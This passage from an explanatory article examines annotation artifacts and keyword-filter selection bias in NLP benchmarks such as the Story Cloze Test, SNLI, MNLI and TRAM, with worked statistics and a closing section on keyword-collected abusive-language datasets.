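Giving BERT the story raises its score by about 10 points on the original test and 13 on the revised one, so the newer model does benefit more from it. Some of the endings-only score may come from the plausibility of the endings rather than their style. "John was happy about being rejected" is a strange sentence whatever came before it, and a model trained on a lot of text may have learned that people rarely enjoy rejection. This kind of cue is more like the SPR dataset's claim that a campaign was sentient than a habit of starting sentences with names.

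*Possible Stories* (2022), a later dataset, avoids the difference between writing tasks by having workers write several questions for the same set of endings, so an ending can be right for one question and wrong for another. A model trained on the endings alone scored 29.1%, compared with 57.2% from the answer options alone on CosmosQA, a similar test. But with both the question and the endings, the *Possible Stories* model scored 86.4%, and adding the story raised that only to 88.5%.

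### The test today

Researchers still use the Story Cloze Test, often with models that haven't been trained on labeled endings. The endings-only scores above are the wrong comparison for these models. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 choose the more probable ending without the story, and every size they tried scored between 51% and 52%. With the story, and a correction much like the ratio above, the largest version scored 84.0%. The style cues evidently don't make right endings more probable in general, so a model has to learn from examples which style goes with which label.

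*GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) uses spoken versions of the test for models that learn language from audio. Its best model picked the right ending 63.2% of the time against wrong endings written by workers, and 90.5% of the time against random endings from other stories. Random endings remove the difference in how right and wrong endings are written, but they introduce another shortcut, because an ending about unrelated people and events is easy to reject by its topic.

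Other current work shows a model both endings and asks it to choose. *TRACESTEER* (2026) does this with language models that produce text by gradual refinement. A model that can compare the endings might notice which one looks like a deliberate mistake. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that recent models beat chance on other tests when they saw only the answer options, but there seems to be no similar result for the Story Cloze Test. Cui and colleagues' 2019 comparison appears to be the latest endings-only check of both versions of the test. The bias doesn't matter for *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026), which uses only the stories' openings and has a model write the endings.

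Another weakness is that a model can choose endings nearly as well when the story's sentences are out of order. The stories do have a clear order. When Mostafazadeh and colleagues shuffled the sentences of 50 random stories, the majority of workers restored the exact order for 86% of them. But shuffling lowered the score of Cui and colleagues' model only from 90.1% to 89.3% on the original test and from 82.0% to 78.7% on the revised one. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), however, use a multilingual version of the test in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* because, in their view, it requires a model to follow how events develop over time.

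The last sentence before the ending mattered much more, and removing it lowered scores by about seven points on either test. In one item, Janet's wrestling match "ended in a tie", which rules out an ending in which she wins first place. Wang and Zhao later used time words to select ROCStories for TRAM, and added machine-written wrong endings, to test whether models understand how events follow one another.

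## How does selecting examples by keyword change what the words predict?

A keyword filter changes how common each word is without changing any sentence or label. A word too rare to matter in the original pool can therefore raise a model's score by many points on the filtered set.

Suppose an NLI pool has 1,000 hypotheses for each label, and someone searches them for a list of time words to make a test of reasoning about time. Most of the listed words, such as "today", are equally common under all three labels and appear in the table as plain time words. The two exceptions are "never", which occurs mostly in contradictions, and "sometimes", which occurs mostly in entailments. No hypothesis contains two listed words.

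| The hypothesis contains | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a plain time word | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| "never" | 5 | 5 | 50 | 60 |
| "sometimes" | 40 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| no listed word | 855 | 890 | 845 | 2,590 |

### Rare cues become common

The filter keeps the 410 items in the first three rows. All 60 hypotheses with "never" pass, whatever their label, so the share of them that are contradictions stays at 50 out of 60, or 83%. But "never" is in only 2% of the pool and in 14.6% of the kept set. For any listed word w:

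p(label | w, kept) = p(label | w)

p(w | kept) = p(w) / p(kept)

The first equation holds because an item with w always passes the filter, so passing gives no further information about its label. The second equation means that every listed word becomes more common by the same factor, 1/p(kept), which here is 3,000/410, or about 7.3. This factor is larger when the filter keeps fewer items. A random sample of 410 items would contain about 8 hypotheses with "never", but the filtered set contains all 60, so a classifier trained on it has as many examples of the cue as one trained on the whole pool.

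A simple rule answers contradiction if the hypothesis contains "never", entailment if it contains "sometimes", and neutral otherwise. It gets 50 + 40 + 990 = 1,080 items right in the pool (36.0%) and 50 + 40 + 100 = 190 right in the kept set (46.3%). In each set, the rule gets 80 more items right than always answering neutral would, which is 2.7% of the pool but 19.5% of the kept set.

The factor would probably be smaller in real data. The time terms that Williams and colleagues counted appear in 36% of MNLI's items and 19% of SNLI's, so filtering for them would make each term about 2.8 times as common in MNLI and 5.3 times as common in SNLI. Contradictions with "never" make up about 1.7% of MNLI's items. If a filter that included "never" kept 36% of MNLI's items, these contradictions would make up about 4.6% of the items kept.

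Filtering can also affect words that aren't on the list, such as the "not" in "not until". The filter keeps only some of the hypotheses that contain "not", so the word's association with each label can get stronger or weaker.

### The labels shift

In the example, the filter keeps 15.5% of the contradictions, 14.5% of the entailments and 11.0% of the neutral hypotheses, so the labels are no longer balanced:

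p(label | kept) = p(label) × p(kept | label) / p(kept)

Contradictions are now 155 of the 410 items, which raises the majority baseline from 33.3% to 37.8% and offsets part of the rule's gain. The rule beats the majority baseline by 2.7 points in the pool and 8.5 points in the kept set. Using the old 33.3% baseline for the kept set would overstate that margin as 13 points.

How much filtering shifts the labels depends on the keywords. Based on the label counts of Williams and colleagues, filtering MNLI for their time terms, or for quantifiers such as "many" and "few", would hardly have changed its majority baseline. Filtering for comparatives and superlatives would have raised it by about 4 points, and filtering for negation by about 13.

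A keyword filter can make words more predictive of the labels even when the majority baseline stays the same, because cues for different labels can cancel out. Suppose the invented list had one more word, found in 50 neutral hypotheses and 5 with each of the other labels. The labels would be almost balanced again, with a majority baseline of 34%, but a rule that used all three cue words would score 51%. There is some indirect evidence that the real time terms were weak cues on average. The three models that Williams and colleagues trained on all of MNLI did about a point worse on items with time terms than on the whole development set, and two or three points better on items with negation. But these models read both sentences, and easy cues could have made up for items that were otherwise harder.

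### Why word statistics can miss the change

PMI is a poor way to detect this effect. It compares p(label | word) with p(label), and filtering doesn't change p(label | word) for a listed word, so the PMI changes only when p(label) does. For "never" and contradiction, it falls from 0.92 to 0.79, although the cue is far more useful after filtering. For the plain time words and neutral, it rises from 0 to 0.22, although exactly a third of the hypotheses with these words are neutral both before and after.

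In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) prefer a significance test, which also takes into account how often a word occurs:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, p₀ is the share expected by chance (a third for SNLI) and n is the number of occurrences. The z statistic works better than PMI for finding common words that are slightly associated with a label, such as "for" and "to", which have the highest z for SNLI's neutral label. But a keyword filter changes none of the three quantities for a listed word. For "never" and contradiction, z is 8.2 in both the pool and the kept set.

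Poliak and colleagues plotted a count for SNLI that would show this change. For each threshold, such as 80%, they counted the sentences containing at least one word that has the same label in at least that share of its occurrences. In the example, "never" and "sometimes" both reach 80%, so sentences with at least one such word make up 3.7% of the pool and 26.8% of the kept set.

In the example, discarding items at random until the labels are balanced would make things worse. This would leave 110 items per label, and the plain time words would now be associated with the neutral label, because they are in 100 of the 110 neutral hypotheses but only about 76 of the entailments and 71 of the contradictions. The rule would be right on about 50% of the items, against a majority baseline of 33.3%, so its margin over the baseline would double from 8.5 points to about 17.

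### What a missing word gives away

Every item in the kept set contains at least one listed word, so if one is missing, another must be there. In the pool, 33% of the hypotheses without a plain time word are neutral. In the kept set, the only hypotheses without one are the 110 that contain "never" or "sometimes", and just 10 of these, or 9%, are neutral. In general:

p(label | no w, kept) = [p(label, kept) − p(label, w)] / [p(kept) − p(w)]

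Statisticians call this kind of selection bias Berkson's paradox, after Berkson's 1946 paper *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. Two conditions unrelated in the general population can look negatively related among hospital patients, because a patient without one must have come in for some other reason. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic, where a patient without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, the bias arises when both variables, or things correlated with them, affect who gets into the sample.

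A keyword filter can create a correlation between the words on its list. Suppose "before" and "after" each occur in 100 of 1,000 items, independently of each other, so that 10 items have both. Filtering for items with either word leaves 190. Of these, 100 have "before", and 10% of those also have "after", just as in the pool. The other 90 all have "after". If "after" is more common with one label, the absence of "before" now predicts that label too, even if "before" itself was never a cue.

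This makes it harder to hide a cue. If someone blanked out "never" and "sometimes" in the invented benchmark, the 110 hypotheses with no visible time word would still be 50% contradictions, 41% entailments and 9% neutral. A classifier that used only the presence of a visible time word couldn't beat the majority baseline, since no label is more common than contradiction in either group. But a classifier that also used other weak cues could combine them with this one, for example by giving less weight to "because" as a sign of neutral when no time word is visible.

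Keyword filters are only one source of selection bias, because text collections are rarely random samples. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) argues that few datasets are free of this bias, and that it can lead language models to associate things that are unrelated in the world.

### Searching premises instead of hypotheses

A filter does less harm if it searches only the premises, because each premise in SNLI and MNLI comes with one hypothesis per label. If a premise contains "now", the filter keeps all three hypotheses, so the labels stay balanced and no word in the premise can predict the label.

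Many filters would search both the premise and the hypothesis, which has an effect between those of searching either one alone. To compare the three options, suppose the invented pool has 1,000 premises with three hypotheses each, and 10% of the premises contain a listed word, regardless of what the hypotheses contain.

| Sentences searched | Items kept | Majority baseline | Cue rule |
|---|---|---|---|
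| none (whole pool) | 3,000 | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| premises only | 300 | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| premises and hypotheses | 669 | 35.8% | 41.7% |
| hypotheses only | 410 | 37.8% | 46.3% |

A filter that accepts a match in either sentence also creates a statistical link between the two, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. If the premise of a kept item has no time word, the hypothesis must have one, so even the premise gives a little information about the label.

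Real premises and hypotheses are not independent. A worker who reads a sentence about time is more likely to write one, so filtering the premises should also make "never" more common in the hypotheses, though probably by much less than filtering the hypotheses for the word directly. Filtering the premises could also change what "never" predicts, because after a premise like "He never smokes", even the entailed hypothesis may well contain the word.

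The balance is also not exact in the published data. When other workers relabeled part of MNLI, the majority disagreed with the writer's label for 5.6% of the items, and 1.8% had no majority label. But these departures are small, and there is no obvious reason for them to favor the same label for every premise with a time word. The Story Cloze Test has a similar asymmetry. A filter that searches only the four-sentence story always keeps the right and wrong endings together, so it cannot directly select for words that mark one of them.

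### Removing the cue words

One could try to fix the example by deleting the items in which the filter has made either of the two words predict the correct label. This can reverse a cue instead of removing it, as Gururangan and colleagues warned about deleting contradictions with "no". Deleting the 50 contradictions with "never" leaves 5 entailments and 5 neutral hypotheses, so the word now rules out contradiction. This new cue is less harmful because it affects only 10 items instead of 60. Deleting only 45 contradictions leaves 5 items of each label, so "never" no longer predicts the label. Gururangan and colleagues likewise suggest that balancing artifacts across labels may be better than eliminating them.

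This kind of deletion can change what a word predicts because it looks at the label, which a keyword filter does not. Gardner and colleagues analyze a simplified case with two labels. They assume that a word is equally common under both, and that someone collecting data rejects an item that has the word and the first label with probability r, then draws another. The share of the word's remaining items that have the second label is then:

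p(second label | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is 50% when r = 0, 83% when r = 0.8, and 100% when r = 1, which corresponds to deleting every contradiction that contains "no". Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring the share back to 50%. Gardner and colleagues use the model mainly to represent the habits of people who write or collect items, and they don't claim that anyone actually works this way, but the model applies literally to deletion.

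Balancing also removes examples. Only 15 of the 60 hypotheses with "never" would be left, and a word that occurs almost entirely under one label would nearly disappear. Gardner and colleagues mention "nobody" in SNLI as an extreme case. A benchmark without such words can't test whether a model understands them.

Some forms of selection do reduce cues. Gardner and colleagues examined SNLI items that an existing method had classed as ambiguous because of how a model's predictions varied during training. After balancing the labels, they found far fewer words significantly associated with a label than in a random sample of the same size. Because that method relies on a model's predictions, it can act on many weak cues at once, whereas a list of suspicious words covers only those that someone thought of.

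### When the words miss the skill

Even if a filter created no cues at all, it could still select the wrong items. Two measures from research on search engines describe how well a word list stands in for a skill:

precision = kept items that need the skill / all kept items

recall = kept items that need the skill / all pool items that need it

Suppose 500 items in the invented pool need reasoning about time, and the filter finds 200 of them. Its precision is 200/410, or 49%, and its recall is 200/500, or 40%.

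Precision falls when a listed word has another sense or plays no part in the answer. "Late" is a time word in "the late train" but means "dead" in "her late husband", and a case-insensitive search for month names also matches "may" and "march". King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, give the example of "sandy", which could refer to a hurricane, two members of Congress, a cookie, a beach or a hair color. Recall falls when an item needs the skill but contains no listed word. For example, "She has repaid the loan" contradicts "She owes the bank money". Recognizing the contradiction requires knowing that the debt ended when she repaid the loan, but neither sentence has an obvious time word.

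People are bad at writing complete keyword lists. King and colleagues gave 43 people, mostly political science students, a sample of Twitter posts about healthcare and asked for keywords that would find the ones about Obamacare. The median list had 8 words. Together, the participants listed 149 different words, but 66% appeared on only one person's list, and no two lists were the same. Nearly all the words were clearly relevant once someone had suggested them. King and colleagues connect this with findings in psychology that seeing several items from a set makes it harder to recall the rest, even though people still recognize them.

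The choice of keyword list also affected the results. In a second version about the Boston Marathon bombings, King and colleagues used each person's list to select posts, then measured the posts' average tone. Depending on the list, the public reaction looked very negative, slightly negative or fairly positive. Many people were expressing solidarity under the hashtag #BostonStrong, so a list without that word could miss many of the more positive posts. King and colleagues note that a selection rule is only guaranteed to avoid bias if it is independent of the variables under study. In an NLI benchmark, the label is one of those variables, and whether an example contains "never" is not independent of its label.

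Poor precision and added cues are separate problems, and solving one may not solve the other. Reading all 410 kept items and removing those unrelated to time would raise precision to 100%, but "never" might predict contradiction just as well among the rest. Dropping "never" and "sometimes" from the keyword list would leave 300 items with balanced labels and no cue, but it would lower recall if any of the lost items needed reasoning about time. Adding more plain time words would reduce the two cue words' share of the kept set and might raise recall, but eventually the new words would probably be ambiguous enough to lower precision.

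Another way to select documents is to search by meaning. Rangreji, Zhong and Field (2026), in *The Effect of Document Selection on Query-focused Text Analysis*, compared several ways of choosing 1,000 documents for a research question from about 171,000 biomedical articles. They had programs summarize the main topics of each selection, then scored how close those topics were in meaning to the question, where a higher score is closer. With one of the programs, TopicGPT, the average was 0.16 for random documents, 0.33 for keyword search, 0.40 for search by meaning and 0.44 for a combination of the two searches. But on a collection of doctor reviews, keyword search beat search by meaning with an older topic program, 0.54 to 0.50. Their keyword search ranks documents by how well they match, so it is less crude than a filter that accepts any item with a listed word.

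Searching by meaning might therefore improve a benchmark's precision and recall, but it would not necessarily prevent the statistical harm. If hypotheses with "never" tend to be about time, any method that reliably finds sentences about time will select many of them, and their association with contradiction will carry over into the benchmark.

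## What did temporal word lists select from SNLI, MNLI and ROCStories?

TRAM, Wang and Zhao's benchmark, has 526,668 multiple-choice questions in ten tasks. More than half of them, 282,144, make up a "temporal NLI" task and come from a search of SNLI and MNLI for time words. Another 67,214 ask for the right ending of a story and come from a similar search of ROCStories and the Story Cloze Test.

Wang and Zhao built TRAM because earlier benchmarks each covered a narrow part of reasoning about time, such as how long events last. They explain the keyword search only briefly, arguing that NLI items often depend on subtle references to time, so a long and varied word list should find many kinds of them. They made a separate list for ROCStories, where people tend to express time more colloquially. With either list, an item passed if it contained at least one matching word.

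### The two lists

| | NLI list | Story list |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 123 words and phrases | 53 words, plus 14 verbs in three forms each |
| Dates and units | "today", "week", "Monday", "October", "summer" | "today", "tonight", "week", "morning" |
| Frequency | "always", "never", "sometimes", "rarely" | "always", "never", "sometimes", "rarely" |
| Starting, ending and delaying | "begin", "finish", "wait", "postpone" | "began", "finished", "lingered", "postponed" |
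| Order and overlap | "before", "after", "until", "while" | "before", "after", "then" |
| Other | "just", "still", "once", "moment" | "suddenly", "eventually", "immediately" |

Many entries on the NLI list have another common meaning. "Fall" can describe a skateboarder falling, "second" can refer to another person in a photo, and "past" can describe where someone is walking. "Last" can mean final, "march" can be a protest, and "still" can mean motionless. "Just" often means "only", and "due" is often part of "due to". "May" is much more common as a verb than as a month, and Wang and Zhao don't say whether their search was case-sensitive. The story list has fewer of these ambiguous words, since it has no months or seasons and leaves out "second", "just", "still" and "past".

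They also don't explain how they handled word endings. Since the story list includes "begin", "begins" and "began", the search probably matched only exact words. In that case, "wait" on the NLI list would not match "waiting", and "day" would not match "days". The published story list may also be incomplete, because "future" is an example in the main text but is missing from the full list in the appendix.

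### How much of the pool passed

SNLI has 570,152 items, and MNLI's training and development sets have 412,702. MNLI's test labels are not public, so the pool had 982,854 items in total. The temporal NLI task contains 28.7% of them, which makes each listed word about 3.5 times as common there as in the pool. (If Wang and Zhao used only one of MNLI's two development sets, the share is 29.0%.)

This is close to what one would expect from a search alone. Williams and colleagues, using a different list, found rates of 19% for SNLI and 36% for MNLI, which work out to 26% of the pool. In *Probing Language Models for Understanding of Temporal Expressions*, Thukral, Kukreja and Kavouras (2021) cite the 36% figure and ask whether so many examples are enough to teach a model about time.

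Wang and Zhao also had people with advanced degrees review the benchmark for relevance and common errors, and did a final check themselves. They don't report how many items anyone read or removed. Reading all 282,144 NLI items would take nearly 800 hours at ten seconds each, so a complete check seems unlikely. The number of items was the same in the 2023 preprint and the 2024 published version.

The filter evidently searched the hypotheses as well as the premises. One sample item pairs the premise "Two guys playing football on a campus green" with the hypothesis "They are practicing before the big game tomorrow", and the only listed words, "before" and "tomorrow", are in the hypothesis. A filter that searched only the premises would have kept the labels balanced.

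### Do the answers depend on time?

Williams and colleagues printed six randomly chosen MNLI items, which give a rough idea of what the NLI list selects. Four of them would pass if the search covers both sentences. The item about the gardening children contains "now", and the one about the first girlfriend contains "until" and "later". The third has a premise about 8 million dollars' worth of emergency housing and a hypothesis that the money "was still not enough to solve the problem". It would pass because of "still", but its label is neutral because the premise gives no information about whether the money was enough. The fourth, from a telephone conversation, would pass because the speaker says "just". Its hypothesis contradicts the premise by denying that anyone noticed something or found it funny.

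Of these four, only the girlfriend item depends on time. Another of the six, from the 9/11 report, starts with "At 8:34" but would not pass the filter, because the word list has no clock times. Six items are far too few to estimate the filter's precision, but they were not chosen to make it look good or bad.

The examples Wang and Zhao picked to illustrate the task should be better than average. The football item must be neutral, since the caption doesn't mention a game the next day. But "They are practicing for their school team" would be neutral for the same reason, so the time words don't affect the answer. The hypothesis also adds a purpose that the caption doesn't mention, a pattern that helps distinguish neutral hypotheses in SNLI.

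In a different example from the Wang and Zhao preprint, the premise is that a woman would have consulted the narrator "this morning" but had no chance, and the hypothesis is that she would have done so "this morning" if she'd had the chance. The premise entails the hypothesis, and recognizing this takes some understanding of "would have". But deleting "this morning" from both sentences would not change the label.

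One of the story examples does need reasoning about time. A man turns the living-room clock back an hour when daylight saving time ends, and then his wife and their two children each do the same. To see why the right ending is "Then we wondered why it got so dark so early", a reader has to work out that the clock is now three hours slow. But the wrong ending, "The kids were not happy", has a negative tone and the word "not", both of which Sharma and colleagues found more common in wrong endings, so a model could also choose correctly without understanding the clock.

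In another story, the narrator wakes up late, panics and rushes to get ready for work. In the right ending, the narrator is still thirty minutes late. Time matters here, but the wrong ending, about getting a job at a local restaurant, is easy to reject because the narrator already has a job.

The clearest example of a story that can be solved without temporal reasoning is one that Wang and Zhao solve themselves to show how they prompted models to reason step by step. A family is having a picnic in a crowded park when two police officers ask to join them. The options are "They were there to take my brother and me to the police station" and "They let us operate the police car lights and siren". Wang and Zhao choose the second because it fits the story's casual, friendly tone, and reject the first as a jarring twist. They never consider when anything happened or in what order. The story contains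 "One day", which is enough to pass the filter.

The Story Cloze item about Karen and her roommate, described earlier, would also pass the filter, because it mentions Karen's first "year" of college. But whether she would like or hate her roommate has nothing to do with time.

One way to avoid this problem is to start from data in which people have already made judgments about time. In *Temporal Reasoning in Natural Language Inference*, Vashishtha, Poliak and colleagues (2020) built more than a million NLI items from four datasets whose annotators had recorded how long events last or in what order they happen. The labels come from those records, so the items are about time even if they contain none of the usual time words.

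### Which known cues got in

The NLI list includes both "never" and "sometimes", the cues for contradiction and entailment discussed earlier. It also includes "time", so every SNLI hypothesis containing "first time", one of the neutral cues that Román Jaimes found, should have passed. "Waiting for", another neutral cue, is more than six times as common, but hypotheses containing it would pass reliably only if "wait" matched "waiting".

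The effect of any one of these words is small. "Never" appears in 5.0% of MNLI's contradictions, or about 6,900 items in the part of MNLI that Wang and Zhao searched. All of these should have passed. They make up 0.7% of the pool and 2.4% of the temporal NLI task. A rule that always answers contradiction when it finds "never" would get all of them right, while guessing would get a third, so the rule gains at most about half a point in the pool and 1.6 points in the kept set. (This ignores SNLI, where the word is probably much rarer.)

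The filter also changed the mix of sources, which could have made labels harder to predict from the hypotheses alone. At the rates that Williams and colleagues found, SNLI would supply 58% of the pool but only 42% of the kept set. Given only the hypotheses, fastText scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI. Weighting these scores by each source's share gives 61.5% for the pool and 59.4% for the kept set. The shift toward MNLI would therefore lower a hypothesis-only classifier's score by about two points, which is more than "never" would raise it. Other listed words, and unlisted words that tend to occur with them, could push the score back up.

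Wang and Zhao report no hypothesis-only baseline, so nobody knows which effect is larger. They describe the labels in this task as imbalanced but don't give the counts or the majority baseline, only the 33.3% expected from random guessing. The labels in SNLI and MNLI are almost exactly balanced, so if the imbalance is substantial, the filter probably caused it.

### Stories with machine-written endings

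The stories have a different problem because GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, wrote most of their wrong endings. The original Story Cloze Test has only 3,742 items with both a right and a wrong ending. Even if all of them passed the filter, 94% of TRAM's 67,214 story items must have come from somewhere else. Wang and Zhao took them from ROCStories, which has no wrong endings. To make one, they gave GPT-2 the first four sentences of a story, followed by the word "unexpectedly", and used its continuation.

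So in nearly all the items, a person wrote the right ending and a machine wrote the wrong one. A classifier might tell them apart without the story, much as Verma's classifier could separate real from fake news because the two came from different sources. The prompt could add a second cue, because a continuation of "unexpectedly" is likely to describe a surprise, and a model could do well by choosing the less surprising ending. The word itself would be a much more obvious cue, but none of the wrong endings that Wang and Zhao print contains it.

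Some evidence suggests that the style of the endings is not a very easy cue. RoBERTa-large, a pretrained network similar to BERT, scored only 84.0% after training on about 1,700 of the story items. If GPT-2's endings were obvious from their style, it should have come closer to 100%. Cui and colleagues' BERT-based model scored 90.1% after training on a similar number of items from the original Story Cloze Test, where people wrote both endings. But the models differ in other ways, and a classifier trained on all 67,214 items might find cues that RoBERTa-large missed. An ending-only baseline would settle this, but Wang and Zhao don't report one.

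The keyword filter ran after GPT-2's endings were added. If the search included the endings, a story with no time words of its own could pass because GPT-2 happened to write "suddenly". Time words would then be more common in the endings, and any difference in how often people and GPT-2 use them would become a more useful cue.

The word list probably had little effect on which stories were included. Schwartz and colleagues had about 100,000 ROCStories. If Wang and Zhao started with the same number and made one item per story, roughly two thirds of the stories passed the filter, and each listed word would be only about 1.5 times as common as before filtering.

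It is also not clear that the stories needed filtering. In *CaTeRS* (Mostafazadeh, Grealish and colleagues, 2016), an expert marked the events in 320 randomly chosen ROCStories and the relations between them, such as one event preceding or causing another. The annotator found 2,715 relations, or more than eight per story. Most were purely temporal, and the 488 causal ones also imply an order. The events were out of chronological order in 23% of cases, so a reader can't always rely on the order of the sentences. When four annotators marked the same 20 stories, they agreed only moderately on the relations, but there is little doubt that ordinary stories contain many of them, with or without a word like "tomorrow".

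This supports using ROCStories as a source for a test of temporal reasoning. But a story can have many temporal relations without any of them affecting the choice between two endings, as the picnic story shows.

### Other tasks in TRAM

TRAM's causality task, one of its smaller tasks, has a safeguard that the NLI and story tasks lack. Like COPA, it has two-option questions about causes and effects. Wang and Zhao selected some of the questions by keywords such as "clock" and "summer" and wrote others by hand. For each question, they added a second with the same options but a different premise, chosen so that the other option is right. A classifier given only the options can't do better than chance on such a pair.

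Wang and Zhao added these mirrored questions after their preprint, doubling the task from 600 to 1,200 questions. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored up to 99.5% in the preprint, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored up to 93.6% in the published paper. The options in the original questions may have hinted at the answers, but the new premises may also be harder.

TRAM also has about 10,300 reading questions from SQuAD, a large dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Wang and Zhao found them by searching for phrases such as "how often", "how long" and "in what year". This filter is more precise than the others because a question that begins with "how long" nearly always asks for a duration. In NLI, a time word can appear anywhere in the item and be unrelated to the answer.

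Even so, the phrases sometimes select the wrong type of question. "How many times" is on the list for questions about frequency, but one example question is how many times a legal exemption process has been used. The passage contains the phrase "six instances", so the answer is six, which is a count and doesn't show how often the process is used.

The added wrong options create another shortcut. SQuAD's answers are always copied from the passage, and Wang and Zhao added two wrong options to each question. They print four of these questions, and in all four the right answer is the only option that appears in the passage. For example, one question asks when the writer Kevin Gilbert received an award, and the options are 1960, 1978 and 2017. The passage mentions 1978, 1990 and 1998. A model could answer correctly by looking for each option in the passage, without reading the question. If the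 wrong options had been 1990 and 1998, the model would have had to work out what happened in each year.

### The published scores

Wang and Zhao tested the chat models without training them, on 300 random items from each of the two tasks. They trained the BERT-style models on 1% of the NLI items and 2.5% of the story items. The table shows their results. For each chat model, it reports the best prompting method, which included five worked examples.

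| | Training or examples | Temporal NLI | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| BERT-base | about 2,800 NLI items or 1,700 stories | 53.0% | 79.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | about 2,800 NLI items or 1,700 stories | 70.0% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | five worked examples | 69.8% | 88.5% |
| Gemini Pro | five worked examples | 72.3% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | five worked examples | 87.7% | 93.6% |
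| Human experts | none | 92.0% | 98.0% |

RoBERTa-large's 70.0% on NLI probably reflects its small training set more than any difficulty with time. The RoBERTa-large model that Thukral and colleagues used was trained on all of MNLI and scores 90.8% on MNLI's matched set. But it scored only 54% on their template-built questions about durations, where always giving the same answer would score 50%, so a model can do well on MNLI without handling time well.

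BERT-base, which was given both sentences, did about as well on TRAM as fastText did on MNLI with only the hypotheses (53.9%). This doesn't show that BERT-base made no use of the premises, since fastText was trained on far more data. A fair hypothesis-only baseline for TRAM would need to use the same 2,800 items as BERT-base, and would probably score below 59%.

The gap between GPT-4 and the experts is also hard to interpret. The experts answered 50 questions per category, and temporal NLI has only one category, so their 92.0% means 46 right answers out of 50. With so few questions, their true accuracy could easily be anywhere between 81% and 97%, which includes GPT-4's score. Some of the experts' apparent mistakes may also be disagreements about the labels. When Williams and colleagues had workers relabel part of MNLI, individual judgments matched the final label 88.7% of the time, about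 as often as GPT-4 matched the labels here.

Scores also changed between the two versions of the paper. In the Wang and Zhao preprint, GPT-4 scored 90.7% on NLI and 96.3% on stories, using 200 test items for each. The later scores are three points lower, but they come from GPT-4 Turbo and a larger sample. Both versions report the best result from multiple runs, which makes the scores slightly too high.

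The two authors also sorted the chat models' mistakes by hand. In the group of four tasks that includes NLI and stories, the most common mistake was overlooking a subtle indication of time, which accounted for 34% of the errors. Three of the four error types are defined as mistakes about time. A model that got the football item wrong would more likely have misjudged what can be inferred from a photo caption, but there is no category for that.

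### Later work on TRAM

No one seems to have published a hypothesis-only or ending-only test of TRAM since 2024, or scores for current models on these two tasks. Neither version of the TRAM paper cites the research on artifacts in SNLI, MNLI or the Story Cloze Test, and the limitations section mentions random guessing but not wording cues. *It's High Time*, a 2025 survey of question answering about time, concludes from tests of other datasets that models rely on "shallow lexical or positional cues", but it provides no such evidence about TRAM.

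*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) cites TRAM as one of two broad benchmarks that showed clear gaps between language models and people in ordering events, judging durations and doing arithmetic with time. TRAM covers those skills in separate tasks that don't depend on the NLI and story filters.

For their own test, Sakhawat and colleagues wrote 360 narratives and asked five models to name the relation between every pair of events in each, choosing from 13 possibilities such as "before" and "overlaps". Always answering "before" was right for 60.7% of the pairs. The best model scored 45.2%, and formatting errors in its answers accounted for most of the gap. On a measure from 0 to 1 that weights the 13 relations equally, the same model scored 0.270 and the constant answer scored 0.058. Without the constant answer for comparison, a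 reader could have mistaken 60% accuracy on this test for considerable skill.

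## What happened when other datasets were collected by keyword?

In other fields, classifiers trained on keyword-collected data have often done well on test items from the same collection and much worse on ordinary text. The size of this drop varies a lot, and keyword collection can also make a task harder.

### Football and sexist tweets

Searching by keyword helps people who study abusive language find enough examples. Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so someone who labels 10,000 random tweets might find only 10 abusive ones. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, lists more than 40 that researchers collected by keyword.

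Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets. Three consisted of a roughly random sample plus added posts that were likely to be abusive, such as those by users who had been blocked for personal attacks. For the other three, the creators had chosen the topics themselves, through search terms or by picking Facebook pages. fastText had F1 scores between 83 and 88 on the roughly random datasets and between 70 and 81 on the ones with chosen topics. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and these scores are averaged over abusive and harmless posts.

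The best score on a focused dataset was 80.5, for tweets that Waseem and Hovy had collected in 2016 with 17 search terms. This was surprising because abuse should be harder to detect without openly abusive words, and only 44% of the abusive tweets in this dataset contained one, compared with 76% in a nearly random Twitter dataset by Founta and colleagues.

Wiegand and colleagues found a possible explanation when they ranked words by PMI. In the nearly random dataset, the words most strongly tied to abuse were swear words, slurs and insults. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, they included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of the sexist tweets were about whether women should be football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues then ran a classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's dataset on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged about 350 (70%) as abusive,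 but at most 25 were.

"Football" seems to have appeared in tweets that matched the search terms, rather than being a search term itself. Filtering by keyword can change what other words predict, and here the change was extreme. At most 5% of the random tweets about football or sport were abusive, but in the dataset, words about these topics occurred almost only in abusive tweets.

The search terms were also cues. "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abuse and "gamergate" with harmless tweets. Removing all 17 search terms lowered the classifier's score from 80.5 to 76.3, and removing 25 topic words instead lowered it to 74.7. Labeling every tweet harmless would score about 39, so most of the classifier's success did not depend on either list. But Wiegand and colleagues picked the topic words from only the 100 highest-ranked words, and they expect there are more topic words.

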